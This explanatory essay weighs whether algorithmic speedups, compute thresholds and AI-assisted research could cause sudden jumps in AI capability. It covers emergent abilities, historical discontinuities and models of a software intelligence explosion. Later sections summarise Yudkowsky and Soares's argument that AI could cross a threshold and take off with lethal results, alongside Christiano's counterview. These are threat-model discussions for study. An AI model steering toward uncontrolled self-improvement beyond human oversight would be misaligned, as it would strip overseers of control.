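Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much depends on scale. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the gain keeps growing with compute.

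In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from separate work. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a small version of GPT-2, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for improvements that need large amounts of compute. This evidence is weaker because his team took the larger figures from the literature and ran its own tests at only one scale.

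### Could more compute have turned GPT-4 into o3?

When ARC Prize published o3-preview's scores in December 2024, Chollet wrote that nobody could have got those results by putting more compute into GPT-4. He meant that the jump came from a new idea. The extra compute could go into training or into inference, so the claim has two parts.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores of GPT-3 (0%), GPT-4o (5%) and o3-preview in its cheaper setting (75.7%) allow a rough calculation of how far extra training compute can replace a faster method. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. If GPT-4o can stand in for GPT-4, and the logit of the score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the answer depends on GPT-3's true success rate, which a score of 0% doesn't reveal.

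If GPT-3 would have solved one puzzle in 200, matching o3-preview would have taken about 3,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or around $150 billion if GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. If GPT-3 would have solved only one in 2,000, the curve is steeper, and about 57 times GPT-4's training compute would have been enough, for around $3 billion. No developer could have afforded $150 billion in 2024, while $3 billion was expensive but conceivable. Chollet's claim is therefore probably right about training, though the scores alone don't prove it.

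Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the shift from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent overall to about ten times more pretraining compute. Even the lower estimate for the puzzles is nearly six times larger, so reasoning may help unusually much on them.

The claim is weaker for inference, because a guess at a puzzle's rule is easy to check. A model can write the guess as a short program, and a computer can run the program on the example grids and discard it if it gets any of them wrong. This makes the puzzles resemble coding problems, where sampling can replace the most training. If GPT-4 wrote a million 500-token programs for each puzzle at its March 2023 price of $37.50 per million tokens, this would cost about $19,000 a puzzle, roughly four times as much as o3-preview's expensive setting.

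A million samples might have been enough, since that many replaced a thousandfold increase in training compute in the best cases that Villalobos and Atkinson found. But they might also have failed, because a program can fit three examples and still give the wrong answer on the fourth grid, and if GPT-4 almost never produces the right rule, even a million attempts won't help. The software that runs and filters the programs is also a method, although a simple one. Running the experiment on all 100 puzzles would cost about $1.9 million at the 2023 price, so somebody could test this half of the claim, unlike the half that requires a $150 billion training run.

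## How often have speedups caused jumps in the record?

Estimates of what an old method would have done with more compute are hard to check, but historical records are another kind of evidence. If speedups often made useless methods useful, some measures of technology should have jumped far above their past trends.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, searched for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The group defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention raises it to 800 now, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a 95-year discontinuity.

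The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it checked. Only ten events caused a large, robust jump. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the group picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

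| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25, not robust |
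| Chess programs, 2008 | Playing strength | 4 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling photographs | 3 to 6 |

None of the ten largest events came from running an existing method faster. The telegraph and the aeroplane overtook ships, the missile overtook aeroplanes, and most of the others set records for size or height. Eli Whitney's gin, which removed seeds from cotton, is closer to a plain speedup of existing work. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that American cotton production was already growing just as fast before the gin. Breech-loading rifles caused no jump in firing rate because other guns already fired about as quickly.

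### AlexNet and chess

The ImageNet contest had run for only two years before AlexNet won in 2012, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare its lead with. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend when measured by the error rate, four by the logarithm of the error rate and six by its reciprocal. The logarithm and the reciprocal are probably fairer, since cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. On all three measures, AlexNet falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts required.

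The record for chess is longer and smoother. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The four-year jump in 2008 came partly from a hardware speedup. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory at about the time that a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained about 120 points, and most of that seems to have come from the new machine. This is a useful gain but not a new ability, since a player rated 120 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about two-thirds of the points between them.

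The ratings of ordinary chess programs rose steadily before and after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Yet people remember the match as a sudden event, and the press covered it heavily as the moment when computers overtook people.

Ten years is also a demanding standard for computing. If computing power per euro grows at least 100-fold per decade, as Cireşan and colleagues estimated, a speedup has to be at least 100-fold to count as a ten-year jump in price-performance, so the roughly 50-fold gain from GPUs wouldn't have counted. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and ten years of growth at that rate is a factor of almost ten million. The study is therefore weak evidence against the idea that constant-factor speedups matter, since few could have met its standard.

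### Reaching the next island

Several of the jumps happened because steady progress in one quantity didn't show in the record until another quantity reached a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the crossing takes about 1,600 miles of range, and the first planes flew a few hundred feet. Planes got faster as their range grew, so the first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

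AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether something similar could happen with AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the range of mental work that people can. One argument for expecting a jump is that a small improvement can bring a large payoff when it crosses a threshold. Boats may improve only a little each year, but at some point a slightly better boat can reach the next island, and its owner can trade somewhere new.

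AI Impacts counters that people see such payoffs coming. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build a gun that fast, without waiting for it to become cheap. The speed of guns would jump, but the value that buyers got for their money would not.

An example shows how much of the jump early spending removes. Suppose a $1,000 boat earns its owner $1,250 by fishing near the shore, while a boat that can reach the island earns $20,000 from trade. The island boat costs $64,000 today, and its cost halves every year.

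| Year | Cost of an island boat | Earnings per dollar if owners wait for a $1,000 island boat | Earnings per dollar if owners buy once trade pays for the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 1 | $32,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $1.25 | $10 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $20 | $20 |

Owners who wait see their earnings per dollar rise 16-fold in the sixth year. Owners who buy as soon as trade covers the cost start trading in the second year, and after that their earnings per dollar only double each year. The range of the best boats still jumps, but in year two, when trade barely covers the cost.

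Now suppose an inventor makes island boats ten times cheaper to build in year three. The early buyers are already trading, so their earnings per dollar rise tenfold, from $2.50 to $25. The owners who were waiting go from $1.25 to $25, a 20-fold gain. A speedup therefore still raises earnings after early spending, but the threshold no longer adds to the gain.

AI Impacts describes its counterargument as theoretical and isn't sure how well history supports it. Nuclear weapons fit it, since they were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly any cheaper for the same destruction. Grace's wider results also fit. She separates product features, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to overall performance or value. The 16 features in the study averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Her example of a jump in a feature that nobody had much reason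 to improve is the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War. It fired shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive, so perhaps nobody had thought such a gun worth building before.

### When early spending doesn't happen

People can't invest early in a technology they don't know is possible. Grace thinks this is part of the reason nuclear weapons arrived so abruptly. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, the weapons were already worth developing on a huge scale, and the United States went on to spend about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI researchers can also miss an easy improvement, as they did for years with the algebra that lets exact attention run without storing its full table of scores.

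A threshold can also be visible but too expensive for anyone to cross. If nobody in the boat example can borrow more than $5,000, trade starts only in year four, when an island boat costs $4,000, and earnings per dollar then jump fourfold. Something like this happened with the Atlantic telegraph. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858, and crowds celebrated in the streets. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. Although everyone could see what a working cable would do for short messages, the next one took eight years. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money and forming companies until it was done.

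Speedups that come from outside a field also weaken the counterargument, because the people who benefit didn't pay to develop them. Computer-vision researchers could not have financed a new kind of chip, but gamers did, and the researchers bought the chips for the price of a gaming card. This is the clearest computing example of an unplanned speedup, yet AlexNet came only three to six years ahead of its short trend.

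### Sudden abilities in language models

Developers of language models often don't know where the thresholds are. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. In the paper's examples, scores stay close to chance over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

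Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an example of an unseen threshold. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model with the same general design, using about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

If abilities appear suddenly at a certain amount of training compute, a constant-factor speedup in training can be enough to produce them. A developer limited to 10²² FLOP would have fallen just short of GPT-3's threshold for addition, but could have reached it with a method 2.3 times as efficient. Wei and colleagues report evidence that better training lowers such thresholds. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. The researchers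 suggest that better data and small changes in design may explain this.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appear under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the target, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option above all the others.

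They model exact matching by assuming that a network with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token, where c is a constant and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as the network grows. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If a five-digit answer is five tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is that number to the fifth power. The table uses α = −0.5 and a starting loss of 2, chosen for illustration.

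| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.00 | 14% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.63 | 53% | 2.3 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.06 | 94% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss falls by the same factor at every step, but the share of fully correct answers rises from almost zero to 90%. A small test exaggerates the effect because the smallest model, which gets about one answer in 22,000 right, will almost certainly score zero on 100 sums and appear unable to add.

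Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition to see whether apparent jumps came from how ability was measured. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they required every digit to be correct but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models, where nobody had reported such jumps before, by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

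*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. A model of a given size has a continuous score that varies between attempts, and the test measures only how often that score beats a pass mark. If the pass mark is 65 and the score has a standard deviation of 3, a larger model that raises the average score from 60 to 70 raises the pass rate from about 5% to 95%. The same arithmetic makes a tenfold speedup look dramatic when many tasks need similar multiples of the compute budget.

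### Later replies

Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this in 2022, noting that exact matching can hide gradual gains and that the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought it was at most a partial explanation, since abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only picks an option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scoring on these tasks is also all-or-nothing. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 33% and a wrong one 34% scores zero, and a two-point shift toward the right answer earns it full marks. When they scored LaMDA on the probabilities it assigned, its jumps disappeared.

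Other work has found jumps that remain when performance is measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad multiple-choice exams during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve only after the training loss had dropped below a certain level.

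*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned to handle longer sums and others didn't, with few in between, even under a continuous measure of error. If this carries over to large models, more compute may raise the chance that a training run acquires an ability, and doing only one run at each size would make that rising chance look like a fixed threshold.

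*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, well below the 100 needed to count as a jump, although most people would call the last step one. The dispute had narrowed by 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, concluded that scoring rules explain some but not all of the reported cases, and that nobody can yet say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

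Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small models or from tracking one model as it trains. Schaeffer and colleagues instead make a claim about how abilities change from smaller finished models to larger ones. So the strict version of emergence, in which large models suddenly gain abilities that smooth measures of smaller models showed no sign of, still has fairly weak support.

### When only full marks count

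A jump in exact-answer accuracy can still matter to users even when a partial-credit score rises smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 is wrong but much better than −9.34. The article also reports Jason Wei's view that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

Whether he is right depends on what the answer is for. If the correct total is $378, an answer of 376 is close enough for estimating the cost of a party but not for paying an invoice. For someone paying invoices, the last column of the table measures usable capability. Suppose she will hand over her bookkeeping only to software that gets at least 90% of its sums right. A hundred-billion-parameter model gets 94% of the digits right but too few of the sums, while a model ten times larger is good enough.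 According to Wei and colleagues, developers have mostly scaled training compute roughly in proportion to parameters, so a method that trained the larger model with a tenth of the compute would give her usable software for about the compute that the smaller model takes now.

Even if the jump is real for her, the developer might have predicted it. Anyone who had measured the loss of the three smallest models could have worked out roughly when a larger one would reach 90%. This is hard in practice because someone has to know which partial score to track. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects in the Quanta article that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

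### Will AI itself cross a threshold?

The broadest version of this question is whether a small improvement could take AI as a whole from limited to overwhelmingly capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think it probably could. They make the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

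One of their examples is nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand rounds. Engineers can get from the first case to the second by adding a little more of the same uranium. Another example is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Evolution enlarged it gradually, yet only humans have reached the moon. If they are right that size made the difference, this would be the most important constant-factor gain in history. They admit that nobody knows where the equivalent threshold for AI lies, or whether greater size alone would be enough to reach it.

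Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more continuous path. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) refers readers to his account. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if many people are trying, someone will build that version first. He expects AI that can grow the world economy by half in a year to arrive years before AI that can double it in a year. He doesn't expect this to be slow by ordinary standards, but he thinks the world will already have changed a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive.

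Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and improved intelligence only when that happened to help. AI developers aim directly at intelligence and spend heavily on it, so they should find the easy gains early. AI Impacts makes a similar objection, and adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains.

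The disagreement is partly about whether people will spend money on a large payoff as soon as they can see it, as the boat example assumes. In exchanges with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that the world often fails to do this, citing its lack of preparation for Covid-19. He thinks an AI developer could pull far ahead by finding something important that its competitors had overlooked. The memory saving in attention shows that such oversights happen in AI, though that one gave a much smaller advantage than a decisive lead.

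Evidence from recent AI progress favours Christiano so far, but not by much. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is equivalent to multiplying by the size ratio between human and chimpanzee brains five or six times. They also accept that METR's time horizons have followed a roughly steady exponential curve. A steady curve doesn't rule out a later threshold, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case depends on one. They think AI that improves gradually until it surpasses people is just as dangerous, and that a threshold would only leave less time to react.

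## Can AI systems that make AI cheaper also make it more capable?

AI research itself could produce the kind of threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. AI systems now help write the code that trains and runs AI models. If the speedups they find let the next system find bigger ones, progress could accelerate without extra compute. Whether this happens depends on how big the speedups are and whether cheaper AI can take over more of the research.

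### Speedups that AI systems have found

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that searches for better programs. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each version. The system stores promising versions in a database and chooses from them the examples that Gemini works on next. The method needs an automatic way to score results, which is easy to provide when the goal is speed.

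AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication that Gemini uses. This sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens an operation by about 19%, so this one must have taken about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5%. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at DeepMind, told VentureBeat that the team looks for pieces where a speedup will have as much impact as possible, so speeding up most other pieces would probably have saved less.

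A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run. But frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the saving equals just over two days of growth. It would take about 230 savings of this size to make training ten times cheaper. In the earlier model, when tasks are widely spread, a 1% speedup brings fewer than one task in 1,000 within budget.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The time it saves researchers may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, tuning an operation like the one in Gemini used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

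Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. These programs probably had more room for improvement than Google's own code, which specialists had already tuned.

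The update also reports that Substrate, a chip company, made its simulations of chip manufacturing several times faster and could then run much larger ones. This resembles crossing a feasibility threshold, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much larger the simulations were, or whether Substrate could have run them before at a higher cost. All of these figures come from Google, which offers AlphaEvolve to business customers.

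### Fifty-two times faster on a test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger speedup. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

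Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The matrix programs in Leiserson's lecture show how large this effect can be, since the fastest ran 53,292 times faster than the plain Python version. That fastest program already used 41.7% of the server's peak speed, so someone who started from it could make the same calculation at most 2.4 times faster on that server.

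The comparison between models and people is more informative than the number 52, because they all started from the same code. It measures only how well they optimise a program towards a goal that someone else has set. The test and results are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results. Anthropic also says that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

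### Why cheaper AI is not enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which better AI speeds up AI research. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, wanted to know when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. He calls this a software intelligence explosion.

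In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of which people can do but only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. An AI that does a task better with the same compute counts as more efficient, because he treats doing a task well and doing it with less compute as interchangeable.

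Research needs all of the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit total research output. The following table shows that output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, using his formula and his central estimate of how easily tasks replace one another.

| Research work that AI can supply, as a multiple of the human staff's | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
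|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

If AI can do half the tasks, making AI ten times more efficient raises research output by only about 28%, from 4.3 to 5.5. Further efficiency gains can't raise output above 5.9, because people still have to do the other half.

Improving capability alone also has a limit. If AI can supply ten times the work of the human staff, raising its share of tasks from 50% to 90% increases output from 4.3 to 11. Output cannot go higher because the combined workforce is 11 times the size of the human one, and automating more tasks leaves less AI labour for each. When AI becomes both cheaper and more capable, output rises from 4.3 to 68.

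Improvements also get harder to find. Researchers find the easy ones first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if better AI increases the amount of research faster than this difficulty grows.

Tadepalli turns this into two ratios, both of which must exceed one:

efficiency ratio = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability ratio = growth rate of the human-bottleneck ceiling / growth rate of research effort

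The ceiling is the most research that people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited, as in the bottom row of the table. A ratio above one means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the ceiling or the efficiency of AI, which is enough to support the next doubling.

### Where the 49% comes from

To calculate the efficiency ratio, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen, giving half the weight to the study of inference prices by Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

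Nobody has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses 96 tasks that METR paid people to complete to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that is still human-only. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, which a software explosion couldn't rely on. These estimates give a capability ratio of 3.45.

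This estimate is based on little data. The main estimate of how fast the amount of work falls as tasks get longer uses only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour cuts the estimated rate of decline by more than half.

To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs.

| | Efficiency ratio | Capability ratio |
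|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the draws | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of draws above one | 56% | 85% |

Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Only the capability ratio exceeded one in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of input combinations that pass, within ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and he writes that such noisy, historical data can't support a precise probability even if the model is right. The model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow progress, and AI with better research judgment than any person, which could speed it up.

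The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The highest of Tadepalli's four estimates is 3.2-fold a year, which would make the efficiency ratio 1.36. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that don't depend on scale and would make the ratio about 0.1. With compute fixed, the lowest estimate arguably deserves more than its one-sixth weight.

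### Tasks that are possible but over budget

In Tadepalli's model, AI either can or can't do a task, regardless of the cost of running it. Once AI can do a task, it can do so with any amount of compute, and a quarter of the compute gives a quarter of the output.

Many research tasks don't divide like this. Suppose an agent needs 40 GPU-hours to find out why a training run keeps crashing, but the laboratory allows only ten because beyond that it would rather use an engineer. An unfinished search may be useless, so the engineer does the job. By Tadepalli's definition AI can do this task, but in practice it remains human work. If a new method makes the agent four times faster, the task fits the budget and joins the automated share, although the agent's answer is no better.

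A speedup can therefore increase the supply of AI labour for tasks that AI already does and let AI do tasks that were previously too expensive. In the table above, a tenfold speedup raised research output from 4.3 to 5.5 with the share of tasks that AI can affordably do fixed at 50%. If the speedup also raised that share to 70%, output would rise to about 16.

This weakens Tadepalli's claim that neither kind of progress can substitute for the other, since one method now improves both. But sustained progress still requires a high efficiency ratio. Even if every task became practical for AI, research output couldn't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, and with fixed compute, AI labour grows only as fast as efficiency. If the efficiency ratio is below one, progress eventually slows down, however many tasks AI can do.

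Cheaper tasks could therefore change the result only in the 7% of draws where the efficiency ratio exceeds one and the capability ratio doesn't. The 49% could rise to 56% at most, and only if cost were the main reason people still do the remaining tasks.

Including cost could also lower the 49%. METR's time horizons are weak evidence of what a laboratory would pay for, and according to Ord's figures, agents cost much more per hour of work near the limit of their abilities. Some of the tasks that Tadepalli counts as automated may therefore be too expensive to automate.

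If so, people keep any task that is either too hard or too expensive for AI, and in the long run the barrier that shrinks more slowly determines how fast the human share falls. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency shrinks the share of tasks that are over budget by κ%. The capability ratio then can't exceed

κ × efficiency ratio / 0.39,

where 0.39 reflects how poorly tasks replace one another in Tadepalli's central estimate. With his efficiency ratio of 1.07, the capability ratio falls below one if κ is less than about 0.36.

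In the earlier example with widely spread costs, a tenfold speedup cut the share of tasks over budget from 60% to 40%, which makes κ about 0.18. If that pace continued, cost would become the tighter limit and the explosion would fail. With tightly bunched costs, κ is much higher near the threshold, and the speedup would produce a burst of automation. If costs follow a bell curve, κ keeps rising as the most expensive tasks come within budget, so cost would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

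Nobody has published the costs and budgets of research tasks, so we can't tell which case is closer to reality. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but it has released only overall shares.

The budget in the example is also more flexible than a weather forecaster's deadline. A laboratory can spend 40 GPU-hours on an important task by giving up three other ten-hour tasks, so a speedup matters most for tasks about as valuable as the work they would displace. Budgets can also grow quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the allowance for each task grew that fast, a task four times over budget would fit within two months without any speedup. That pace can't last, because a share can't exceed 100%.

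Other tasks stay with people because AI does them badly at any price, and a speedup doesn't change that.

### Experiments need compute as well

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If each new idea takes a training run to test, a thousand AI researchers may be waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers and compute replaced each other easily when the study counted all research compute, but not at all when it counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

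Speedups can loosen this limit. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep doing so. An AI system that halves the compute an experiment needs lets a laboratory run twice as many on the same chips. But if larger models need larger experiments, efficiency has to improve fast enough to offset that growth.

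Eth and Davidson start at a later stage than Tadepalli, when AI can already do all of AI research. No tasks still require humans at that stage, so their analysis has no equivalent of the capability ratio. They conclude that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Tadepalli gives their range for the ratio of these two rates as 1 to 4.

They estimate that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months. Using that rate would raise Tadepalli's efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 1.6. But they got that rate by averaging a slower estimate from training with a faster one from prices, and prices fell partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank.

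Eth and Davidson also point to what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, in which a developer uses a more efficient training method to train a better model for the same money. The better model can have abilities that the old one would lack no matter how much it was run, so this can raise capability even by Tadepalli's definition.

### How much better research would have to get

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more research gets done when AI improves by a given amount, which avoids having to count tasks. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

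By one estimate, each extra point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a further 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more effort. If a one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15% more productive, that provides the extra effort needed for the next point, and progress can accelerate by itself.

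Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, partly because AI speeds up only some research tasks.

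This measure is based on what researchers get done, so it already includes any work that became practical along the way and can't separate that effect from AI becoming better at the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so progress could exceed the 15% threshold later. That threshold is uncertain because it comes from estimates of how fast algorithms improved and research effort grew in the past.

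| Study | What self-sustaining acceleration needs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | After AI can do all AI research, software must improve faster than research effort grows | Ratio of 1 to 4; needs to exceed 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One more index point must make research at least 15% more productive | About 9% |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability ratios must both exceed 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |

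The estimates disagree less than they seem to because they cover different periods. Eth and Davidson describe what would happen after full automation, Cunningham and colleagues describe the past two years, and Tadepalli projects past rates into a future in which AI does most research tasks. Progress could therefore fall short of the condition today and meet it later.

### Growth spurts

If AI progress accelerates, the acceleration may be temporary, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to speed up some parts of model training more than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't speed up then make up a growing share of the cost, so further gains shrink.

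Some improvements also have a low limit. An operation that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes a finished model run faster. Such speedups raise the kind of efficiency that is scarcest in Tadepalli's model, but they are also the most likely to reach their limit. New model designs have more room for improvement but are harder to test.

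METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors on its July version, lists several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute. It says that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

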